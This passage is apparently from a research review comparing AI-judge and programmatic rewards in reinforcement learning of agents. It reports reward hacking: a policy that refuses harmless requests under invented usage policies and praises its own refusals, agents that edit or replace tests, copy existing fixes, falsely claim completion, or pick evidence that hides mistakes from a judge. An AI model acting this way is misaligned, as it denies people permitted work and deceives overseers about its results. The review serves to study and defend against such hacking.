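The researchers first trained small Qwen judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges' scores as rewards. They graded the results with the larger model, as Wan and colleagues did with OSWorld's rules.

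With the judges that didn't reason, the training reward rose, usually to the maximum, while the larger model's scores eventually fell. Using a larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge grading criteria written by the larger model didn't prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose slowly at first, then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's responses and found that it was earning high scores by refusing harmless requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding an assessment that praised its own refusal. When asked for an essay about good habits, for example, it refused and made up a rule against writing essays. The larger model kept accepting such responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target them.

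The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). The strategy was less effective on hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. A version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

Comparing J and G would not have revealed this hacking, because both judges accepted the same bad responses. The small reasoning judges were trained on the larger model's written reasoning, which may have passed on its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the policies fooled only the training judge, and the larger model's scores revealed the hacking.

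A judge's agreement with the larger model poorly predicted how the larger model would rate policies trained with that judge. On the agreement measure, where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the larger model gave low ratings to policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge and high ratings to those trained with the smaller one.

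Reasoning judges don't always lead to such behavior, since real tests confirmed the gains from SWE-World's reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues couldn't train a matching policy on a programmatic reward because there was no comparable test for their requests.

### Evidence collected for the judge

An agent can make a judge's work easier by showing that it has completed the task. *SmartSnap* trains phone agents to do this. After finishing a task, the agent selects steps from its record as evidence. If the record lacks good evidence, the agent can take further actions to produce some. After adding a browser extension, for example, it might look in the toolbar for the new icon.

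The judge, DeepSeek-R1, receives the instruction, the agent's final message and the selected evidence. Each piece of evidence is an action paired with the environment's response. The agent selects these pairs by number, so it can't alter their contents.

The agent receives 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 for completing the task if at least two of three judgments are positive. It loses 1 for badly formatted output. The reward also discourages long submissions because the designers feared that large amounts of evidence could mislead the judge.

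An agent that fails but submits relevant evidence receives a reward of 0.2 if it admits the failure. If it falsely claims success instead, it receives 0.2 when the judge rejects the claim and 1 when the judge accepts it, so a false claim can raise the reward but never lower it. SeekJudge, by contrast, slightly reduces the reward when an agent falsely claims completion, and under its instructions, the judge must not treat an unverified claim as evidence.

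The designers trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on AndroidLab's 138 tasks. Each model first had supervised training on examples of completing tasks and submitting evidence.

| Model | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
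| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

During reinforcement learning, the agents came to submit about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task and took fewer turns. The designers interpret the shorter attempts as greater efficiency, but they also note that the agents gradually overfitted the training tasks. Repeated practice on the same tasks could also shorten attempts. The Llama agent at first submitted its last few screens and later only the last one, so it may have learned a fixed habit rather than how to choose evidence.

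Selected evidence can also hide mistakes. Suppose an agent records an expense correctly but deletes another entry while doing so. It can submit the screen showing the new expense and omit the deletion, and the judge is instructed to assume that anything not shown didn't happen. GLM4, another language model, is the final grader and reads the whole attempt, so it is more likely to notice the deletion.

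*SmartSnap* doesn't use AndroidLab's built-in rules, on the grounds that writing such rules by hand takes too much work. It includes no matched agent trained on a programmatic reward and no programmatic check of the final scores. A state check doesn't reward an agent for providing evidence, so it would probably do little to encourage that behavior, but *SmartSnap* doesn't test this.

Rewarding good working habits can teach an agent to imitate them without doing useful work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether an agent followed a desirable process, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting its code. The paper warns that an agent could satisfy this judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. It therefore adds a program that detects pointless repetition and similar patterns, and that can only subtract reward.

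### Passing tests without repairing the bug

Programmatic rewards can teach agents their own set of shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several for software tasks: changing or deleting tests, writing code that works only for the tested inputs, and ending the program early with a signal of success. An agent can also find the developers' fix and copy it instead of working out its own.

Developers have seen such copying in their own training runs. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early experiments took fixes from a repository's later history or from leftover copies of the finished code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that looked up the project's current code or its public records online. The copied patch may be correct, so the test result is not a false positive in the usual sense. But the reward still reinforces searching for existing answers, which won't help with a bug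 that nobody has fixed.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often coding agents took possible shortcuts during the development of a training system. Before the developers added defenses, agents read the repository's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. These figures don't show how often the shortcuts earned a reward, and reading a project's history can also be a normal part of debugging.

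*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports an automated review of software agents' attempts. Agents searched the repository's history in about 21% of attempts, and these attempts passed the tests 56.6% of the time. They tampered with tests in 3.7% of attempts, which passed 47.3% of the time. The pass rate for all attempts was about 60%, so neither behavior was associated with higher reward on average. However, agents may turn to shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, where a single successful shortcut in a group of failed attempts gets a large advantage.

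Most defenses change the environment rather than the reward. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes future fixes from the repository and applies the agent's patch in a separate environment with protected tests. *The Verification Horizon* also adds a judge, Qwen-Turbo, which reviews each attempt's commands, network use and edits during training. The judge can check how the agent produced its patch, which the tests can't.

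A judge used alone wouldn't necessarily discourage an agent from copying the fix. Shum and colleagues trained their judge, SWE-RM, on test results, so an attempt that copied the fix and passed the tests would have counted as a success in its training data.

### Whether tests teach cheating

Agents trained on tests don't necessarily become more likely to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares ordinary coding tasks with tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on. It measures cheating on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description. Both models had already received character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values.

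Ordinary training reduced both models' cheating on the benchmark's repository tasks. On shorter coding problems, the first model's cheating rate was 0.5% after ordinary training and 52% after training on the hackable tasks. The second model's rates were 6.4% and 13%. The opportunity to cheat during training therefore affected cheating more than the use of programmatic rewards did.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave models permission to change the program that graded them, which made cheating even easier. The models learned to replace the checks with code that always passed. The researchers chose this setup to make hacking easy to study, not to represent normal training.

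The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the related models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which had more extensive reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often. The comparison links hacking to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the type of reward matters because it doesn't include a model trained on a judge's rewards.

### Satisfying the letter of a rule

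A model can also exploit a programmatic reward without touching the tests or finding a leaked answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. For example, the model sees several trains and has to explain why some go east, with a rule such as "trains with a red car go east." A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which labels every example correctly without giving a general rule.

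A simple check compares the answer's labels with the examples and accepts a list that identifies trains by name. A stricter check first renames all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with the same method, one on a simple check and the other on a stricter one. A gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept widening under the simple check, but it stayed near zero under the stricter check. This gap is similar to J − G, except that a second program detects what the first one misses.

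They also tested finished models. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels. Some answers embedded the list in what looked like a general rule, which might also have fooled a judge.

The puzzles require a single answer, so the experiment doesn't involve agents. *ZeroSearch* describes a similar case with an agent, which gave overlong answers.

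### What matched runs exist

Attributing a behavior to one kind of reward requires a matched run with the other kind in which the behavior is absent or rarer. The table lists the available evidence.

| Behavior | Reward | Evidence from training | Matched run with the other kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the judge but failing the rules | Judge | Desktop agents, largest gap with CUAJudge | Yes, but without a second check of the rule-trained agents |
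| Unsupported claims of completion | Judge | Indirect, from desktop and web agents | None |
| Invented policies and self-praise | Judge | Chat models only | None |
| Selecting evidence | Judge | Phone agents deliberately trained to do it | None |
| Repeating actions for show | Judge | A warning, without measured rates | None |
| Copying an existing fix | Tests | Several software agents | None that measured it |
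| Editing tests | Tests | Software agents, 2.4% to 19.4% before defenses | None that measured it |
| Listing answers instead of finding a rule | Programmatic check | Logic puzzles only | None, only a stricter programmatic check |

Shum and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of how often agents copy fixes or edit tests, since they trained one software agent with rewards from tests alone and another with rewards from SWE-RM alone. They compared the agents' success rates but not how the agents obtained their patches. Reviewing the two agents' recorded commands could show whether one took shortcuts more often.

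The better-controlled experiments compare two judges or two programmatic checks. CUAJudge's gap grew far more than SeekJudge's on the same tasks, and on logic puzzles a stricter check prevented shortcuts that models learned under the simple one. These results show that the quality of a judge or check affects what a model learns. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of choosing a judge over a program.

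## Differences between the training runs other than the source of the reward

Agents trained with a judge and agents trained with a programmatic check usually differ in more than the source of their reward. The judge may give finer-grained scores than the check, have been trained on the check's results, or be able to do the task itself. These differences can create or hide a gap between the agents.

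### Graded scores and pass-or-fail scores

SeekJudge gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1 and adds a value for each step, while OSWorld's rules mostly give 0 or 1. An agent trained on SeekJudge might do better because of the finer scale rather than the judge. Wan and colleagues, who built SeekJudge, tested this by training UI-TARS on the Impress tasks with three versions of SeekJudge's reward. The table gives success rates under OSWorld's rules.

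| Reward | Scale | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | Pass or fail | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge | Pass or fail | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge | Score from 0 to 1 | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge | Score from 0 to 1, with step values | 30.1% | 38.8% |

The rules and the pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge use the same scale, so a finer scale can't explain the 5.5-point gap between them on the test tasks. Switching SeekJudge from pass or fail to a continuous score lowered test success by 2.3 points, and adding the step values raised it by 5.2 points. The step values make the scale finer, but they also change what the reward measures, because they reward completed subgoals and penalize false claims.

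The experiment covers one agent and 23 test tasks, so 5.5 points is little more than one task. Results from one group of tasks may not carry over to another. In a separate experiment, Wan and colleagues also added each step's value directly to that step's reward. UI-TARS gained 1.5 points on Impress but lost 10.0 on the operating-system tasks. Qwen lost 4.6 points on Impress and gained 10.3 on the operating-system tasks.

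The comparison lacks a control run with a graded programmatic reward. For example, if the task is to change a slide's background color, a script could give half credit for changing the right slide to the wrong color. An agent trained on rewards like this could then be compared with one trained on SeekJudge's continuous score.

The same question applies to SWE-RM, which gives continuous scores, while the tests give 0 or 1. Shum and colleagues could have rounded SWE-RM's scores to 0 or 1 and trained another agent on them. Making the test reward more fine-grained is harder. Tasks in SWE-World's dataset have an average of 2 fail-to-pass and 42 pass-to-pass tests. If the reward were the share of tests passed, a patch that changes nothing would earn 95% on a task with those numbers of tests. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests would avoid this but leave only three possible scores.

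### Labels shared by the judge and the check

Wan and colleagues fitted SeekJudge's calibrator, the regression model that turns the judge's five ratings into a trajectory score, on about 1,000 attempts that OSWorld's rules had labeled. The same rules later graded the trained agents, so the calibrator may have brought the judge's scores closer to the rules' results than they would be on tasks without rules.

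The attempts used to fit the calibrator came from "the tasks of the three domains", and the paper doesn't state whether this includes the test tasks. If it does, some information about the test tasks entered the reward, but probably not much. The calibrator receives only the five ratings, not the task or the agent's actions, so it can learn how much each rating should count but not the solution to a particular task.

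Wan and colleagues measured the calibrator's contribution by replacing it with a different regression model, fitted on three benchmarks for judges, and training UI-TARS on Impress. This agent succeeded on 36.5% of test attempts, compared with 38.8% for the agent trained with the calibrator and 30.4% for the one trained with the rules. The calibrator therefore accounts for about 2.3 points of SeekJudge's 8.4-point lead over the rules in this setting, and something else accounts for the other 6.1 points.

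The replacement also depended partly on rules, because the labels of one of its three benchmarks, OmniGUIRewardBench, come from rules. People labeled the other two. A better control would have been the regression model that Wan and colleagues fitted on just one of the human-labeled benchmarks, CUAStepBench. On OmniGUIRewardBench, the judge's F1 score was 85.0 with this model and 85.1 with the model fitted on all three. Training an agent with the CUAStepBench model would have shown whether SeekJudge needs rule labels.

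SWE-RM depends on shared labels much more heavily than SeekJudge does, because the labels for all of its roughly 100,000 training trajectories came from test results. Developers without a programmatic check could plausibly have people label the 1,000 attempts that SeekJudge's calibrator needs, but labeling 100,000 software trajectories by hand would take far more work.

SWE-RM's training tasks also overlapped with the policy's. Shum and colleagues trained another verifier only on SWE-smith, a dataset that the policy's training didn't use. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, it had an AUC of 0.781 and a calibration error of 0.033, close to the finished SWE-RM's 0.783 and 0.051. It ranked attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max less well, with an AUC of 0.736, compared with SWE-RM's 0.768. Using this verifier as the reward would show how much the verifier-only agent's results depended on the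 task overlap, although the verifier's labels would still come from tests.

### Knowledge that the judge adds

A judge can reward an agent for how it does a task as well as for whether it succeeds. SeekJudge's instructions for classifying steps have the judge work out the correct workflow, then classify a step as off the path if an agent that knew the workflow wouldn't have taken it. If UI-TARS looks for the slide background in the wrong menu before finding it in the right one, OSWorld's rules give the same reward as for a direct route, while SeekJudge can lower the reward for the detour.

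Much of SeekJudge's knowledge of the applications may come from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash, whose judgments it learned to imitate. The agents have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so some of their improvement could come from that knowledge. Fine-tuning both agents on the larger models' successful attempts before reinforcement learning would help control for this. If the judge-trained agent still did better, the larger models' knowledge would be a less likely explanation for its advantage.

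SWE-RM and its policy started from the same base model, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because SWE-RM also learned from attempts by stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, and the test results of those attempts. Fine-tuning the tests-only agent on the successful attempts from that dataset would give it some of the same information.

A reference answer gives the judge even more specific knowledge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, in which models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without them. In the software studies whose judges could read the reference patch, the corresponding control would be to train another agent with the same judge but without showing the judge the patch.

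Programmatic checks also contain knowledge of the solution, since whoever wrote a test knew how the repaired program should behave. But a pass-or-fail test gives the agent very little of that knowledge per attempt, while a judge that knows the solution can also give partial credit to an attempt that comes close.

### Unequal treatment of the training runs

Wan and colleagues gave SeekJudge a calibrator, a continuous score and step values, while the other two judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, supplied only their usual pass or fail. On Impress with UI-TARS, SeekJudge beat CUAJudge by 5.4 points with its full reward but by only 2.5 points when it too was limited to pass or fail. More than half of the lead therefore came from additions that CUAJudge didn't get.

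Calibrating the other judges' verdicts would not have made them better rewards, because a calibrator can only replace "pass" and "fail" with two other numbers, and group normalization removes the effect of that change as long as a pass still scores higher. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers could have trained agents on information the other judges produce before their final verdicts, such as the share of requirements that CUAJudge considers met or the share of milestones that OS-Themis confirms. Without such runs, the results don't show that the other judges are inherently worse as rewards.

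In the SWE-RM experiment, the hybrid reward subtracted 0.5 for unfinished attempts, while the tests-only reward apparently had no such penalty. Shum and colleagues don't state whether the verifier-only run used the penalty.

The penalty for unfinished attempts can train an agent even without a verifier. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task fail and four of them are unfinished. With a plain test reward, every attempt earns 0 and the policy gets no update. With the penalty, the unfinished attempts earn −0.5, and group normalization gives them an advantage of −1.73 and the other failures an advantage of 0.58. The policy then learns to finish its attempts, although no model has judged them.

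Small penalties can have large effects. Two penalties of 0.1 raised the score of Xu and colleagues' F1-trained search agent by 3.8 points. The hybrid agent beat the tests-only agent by 3 points. A run with test results and the hybrid run's penalty, but without the verifier, SWE-RM, would show how much of that lead came from the verifier. The comparison between the tests-only and verifier-only runs is unaffected if neither used the penalty.

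### Tasks that code can check

Direct comparisons need tasks that a program can check, so they all leave out tasks such as improving the layout of a slide, where many different results are acceptable and it may be unclear whether an attempt succeeded.

SeekJudge's accuracy varies with the kind of attempt. Its AUC was 0.935 on AgentRewardBench and 0.920 on OmniGUIRewardBench, but 0.808 on CUAStepBench. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench from attempts whose outcomes weren't clear from the screenshots, keeping those on which SeekJudge's teacher models gave uncertain verdicts. People also find these attempts hard to judge, and an independent expert agreed with the final labels on 80.9% of them. The lower AUC suggests that SeekJudge would also make more errors on tasks with unclear outcomes, though the increase would probably be smaller than on a benchmark selected for hard cases.

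Selecting tasks that have reliable checks can also make judges look worse relative to checks. On AgentRewardBench, a set of human-labeled attempts at web tasks, the benchmark rules accepted 55.9% of successes, while SeekJudge accepted 79.2%. The rules were right more often when they accepted an attempt (83.8% against 74.2%), but they rejected so many successes that their F1 score was 9.5 points lower. A judge could have a larger advantage on tasks where the rules miss this many successes than on tasks with reliable checks.

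Shum and colleagues removed very easy and very hard tasks, which probably helped the agent trained only on tests, because it learns nothing from a task when all its attempts have the same result. On an unfiltered set, the verifier could still rank those attempts, which would help if the rankings were good and add noise if they weren't.

For tasks that code can't check, the natural comparison is between an agent rewarded by a judge and one rewarded by people. This would be expensive because people would have to grade the attempts, and each of Wan and colleagues' training runs produced 4,800. A cheaper option would be to test whether the judge does worse on checkable tasks with many valid solutions than on those with only one. That wouldn't cover tasks where success is a matter of taste.

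### Models that improve under random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1 between runs. The model scored 49.4% before training on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| An answer earned a reward if it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
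|---|---|
| Was correct | 29.1 |
| Matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matched a chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Won a random draw with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Had the required format | 13.8 |

A worthless judge tested on this model could have appeared to provide almost three quarters of the benefit of a correct check. Experiments that find a judge and a check equally good are especially vulnerable, because both agents may have improved for reasons unrelated to their rewards.

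The gains depended strongly on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random and incorrect rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained clearly more from correct rewards on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data was collected. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. Instructing the untrained model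 to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because GRPO clips its updates. With a clipping limit of 20%, once a word's probability has fallen by more than 20%, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down, but a positive advantage can still push it up. The reverse holds once the probability has risen by more than 20%. A word that starts at a probability of 0.9 can fall by 20% but can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. Clipping can therefore only push this word up. Over many updates, the model increasingly favors what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain over 650 steps, and results varied by chance from run to run.

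*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a more recent benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problem statements and answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

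The untrained Qwen models scored much higher without the standard chat format, so much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 may have come from learning that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue for a related control, in which a trained model should at least beat its untrained version prompted with a few worked examples.

Later papers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization explanation and looks for the model layers involved. It counts problems as leaked if the model solved them only after training, but the model could have learned to solve some of them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that its training data was not contaminated, because none of its datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't answer Wu and colleagues,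 whose evidence concerns the test problems. Gupta and Joshi call the question unresolved and add another explanation, that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family.

In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues are more cautious than before about what the gains mean. They attribute the gains to clipping and state that large gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements".

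Agents could improve for similar reasons. A policy that usually writes valid tool calls and declares when it has finished may do so more consistently after almost any training, which could raise its success rate. SWE-RM's policy and both agents in the SeekJudge comparison come from the Qwen family, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL model. But the results for mathematics don't show that these agents would improve under random rewards.

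Existing agent experiments give some indirect evidence that the reward matters. The software agent trained on a poorly calibrated verifier scored 8 to 15 points below the tests-only agent, so the model didn't benefit equally from every reward. The desktop results are less clear, because UI-TARS had almost the same average test results with OSWorld's rules as with OS-Themis. Both policies may have learned little that transferred beyond what they would have learned from a random reward. Wan and colleagues' comparison includes no untrained agent or random-reward run that could test this.

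Training an agent with random rewards measures how much it improves without useful feedback. If this agent scores close to the agents trained with judged and programmatic rewards, the similarity between those two is weak evidence about the judge. If it stays near the untrained agent while the other two improve by the same amount, the judge's feedback was probably about as useful as the programmatic reward.

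The random rewards should resemble the judge's scores in everything except their connection to the attempts. One way to do this is to shuffle the judge's scores among the attempts at the same task. If four attempts receive scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the shuffled run assigns those four scores at random. Group normalization then produces advantages of the same size, so the two runs differ only in whether high scores go to better attempts.

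*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* used a similar control for software agents, and random scores gave no improvement over tests alone. But the random scores replaced only the judge's small contribution, and the main reward still came from the tests. To find out whether a judge can replace a programmatic check, random scores would have to replace the whole reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend including random-reward and format-reward runs as standard baselines, using models from more than one family, and testing on problems newer than the models.

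## Which grader scores the finished agents

Even if two training runs differ only in the source of the reward, researchers have to choose a grader for the finished agents. The available graders are mostly the same programs and judges that supply rewards, and using one can favor the agent that trained on it. The table shows the four possible combinations of training reward and grader, with the average test results that Wan and colleagues reported for OSWorld's rules and SeekJudge.

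| | Graded by the rules | Graded by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the rules | 22.9% (UI-TARS), 30.2% (Qwen) | Not reported |
| Agent trained on SeekJudge | 28.0% (UI-TARS), 31.6% (Qwen) | Qwen only, and only on training attempts |

Their comparison uses only the left column, as does Shum and colleagues' comparison of software agents. The web experiment by He and colleagues uses only the right column. GPT-5 graded all the agents in that experiment, including one trained on verdicts from the related GPT-5-mini. None of these experiments shows whether the agents would rank in the same order under the other kind of grader.

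### Winning and losing under the rules

An agent trained on a rule learns to produce whatever the rule accepts, which can distort grading. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives an example from WebArena, where a task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered correctly in a full sentence but failed because the rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park". An agent trained on such rules would learn to give the name alone, while an agent trained on a judge would have little reason to.

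Suppose an agent trained on a judge completes 44% of the test tasks and an agent trained on rules completes 40%. Suppose also that the rules accept 75% of the first agent's successes, 90% of the second agent's, and 2% of either agent's failures. The measured success rates are then 34.1% and 37.2%, so the worse agent appears to be 3 points ahead. A lower score under the rules therefore doesn't show that a judge-trained agent completes fewer tasks.

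A win by the judge-trained agent is more informative. In this example, it would have to complete 48% of the tasks to tie. If the rules' errors favor the agent trained on those rules, a judge-trained agent that still wins is probably better by more than the measured gap.

The size of this handicap depends on how much the training and test checks have in common. OSWorld's scripts differ between tasks, so a trick that satisfies one training script may be useless on a new task. A judge can also learn to favor what the rules reward, as SWE-RM could from its test-based labels and SeekJudge from its calibrator. SeekJudge's lead on held-out tasks is therefore good evidence that training with it gave the agents useful skills, but the handicap it overcame may have been small.

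Grading with the judge would reverse the bias. By the end of training, CUAJudge was far more lenient than OSWorld's rules toward the agent trained on its rewards, so its verdicts would have made that agent look much better than the rules did.

### Errors on web and desktop tasks

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' rules had 55.9% recall and 83.8% precision, so they reported a success rate about two thirds as high as the experts' rate (55.9 / 83.8 = 0.67). All 12 judges in the study overstated success, by 6% to 57%, and none had a precision above 70%.

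A grader that understated every agent's success by a third would still rank them correctly. On WebArena, however, the errors varied between agents.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The success rate measured by the rules was 89% of the experts' figure for Qwen but only 56% for Claude. Lù and colleagues didn't train these agents on either grader, so a rule can favor one agent even when neither was trained on it, perhaps because of how the agent words its answers or which tasks it solves. The experts scored GPT-4o 9 points above Qwen, while both the rules and the judge scored Qwen slightly higher. Although Qwen's lead was only two or three tasks, it shows that two graders with opposite biases can produce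 the same wrong ranking.

The experts' labels can also be disputed. A second annotator agreed with the success labels on 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena attempts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labeled successful and considered 8 of them failures. They count an attempt as failed if the agent did something significant that the user didn't ask for, such as buying a warranty along with a product. AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success, which may explain some of the disagreement. Under the stricter definition of success, the rules would probably understate the success rate by less.

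For graphical interfaces, the best evidence about errors in rules comes from Wan and colleagues' blind re-check of 71 attempts on which Codex and a benchmark's rules disagreed. The reviewer agreed with Codex on 48 of them. If the reviewer was right, the rules misgraded at least 48 of about 1,000 attempts and Codex misgraded at least 23. The true numbers may be higher, because the reviewer didn't check attempts on which the two agreed. If the reviewer relied on screenshots, they could also have missed evidence in a file or hidden setting that only the rules checked.

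The re-check doesn't show that SeekJudge is more accurate than the rules. SeekJudge disagreed with the same benchmark's rules on about 15% of attempts, twice as often as Codex did.

### Audits of software benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49, the tests required specific implementation details. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the other 7 had various flaws. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives this name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

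The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 362 problems outside the audit probably have few tests that reject every reasonable fix, since o3 solved them consistently. But they may have tests that accept wrong fixes, and an audit of frequently failed problems is poorly suited to finding those. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems with incorrect patches.

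These errors matter for Shum and colleagues' result, in which the hybrid-trained agent solved 15 more problems than the tests-only agent. If both agents failed all 82 flawed problems, the hybrid agent's lead on the other 418 would be 3.6 points instead of 3.0. Wrongly accepted patches could raise or lower the lead, and 5.2% of the benchmark is 26 problems, more than the 15-problem lead. The tests-only agent may have learned to produce more such patches, in which case the benchmark understates the hybrid agent's lead.

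OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. Two agents trained from the same model start with the same memorized material, but rewarding one of them for passing tests could teach it to use that material more often. No known comparison of test and judge rewards has checked for this.

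OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

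Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both may have missed some broken ones. The description also doesn't mention mixing in unflagged tasks as controls, which would have shown how often the reviewers faulted sound tasks.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main problem, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but only 482 to 531 tasks are sound by the two counts, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

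Training tasks probably have at least as many flaws. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, while automated pipelines built most of the tasks that Shum and colleagues used for training. If a training task's tests reject every correct patch, an agent trained only on tests learns nothing from that task, while a judge can still reward good attempts. If the same flaw appears in a grading task, both agents fail it, which hides part of any difference between them. An agent trained with a judge could therefore outperform one trained on faulty tests, then lose that lead once someone repairs the training tests.

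### Repairing the checks

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for finding such faults. It covers whether agents can complete a task only if they have the skill it is meant to measure, whether a positive score means that the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known flaws. For tests, Zhu and colleagues recommend human review and measures such as code coverage. State checks should accept every valid end state, detect changes outside the task, and be hard to pass with a trivial change. Developers who use a judge should show that it is accurate and consistent, agrees with people and resists manipulation. Seven of ten popular benchmarks had flaws in how they scored outcomes.

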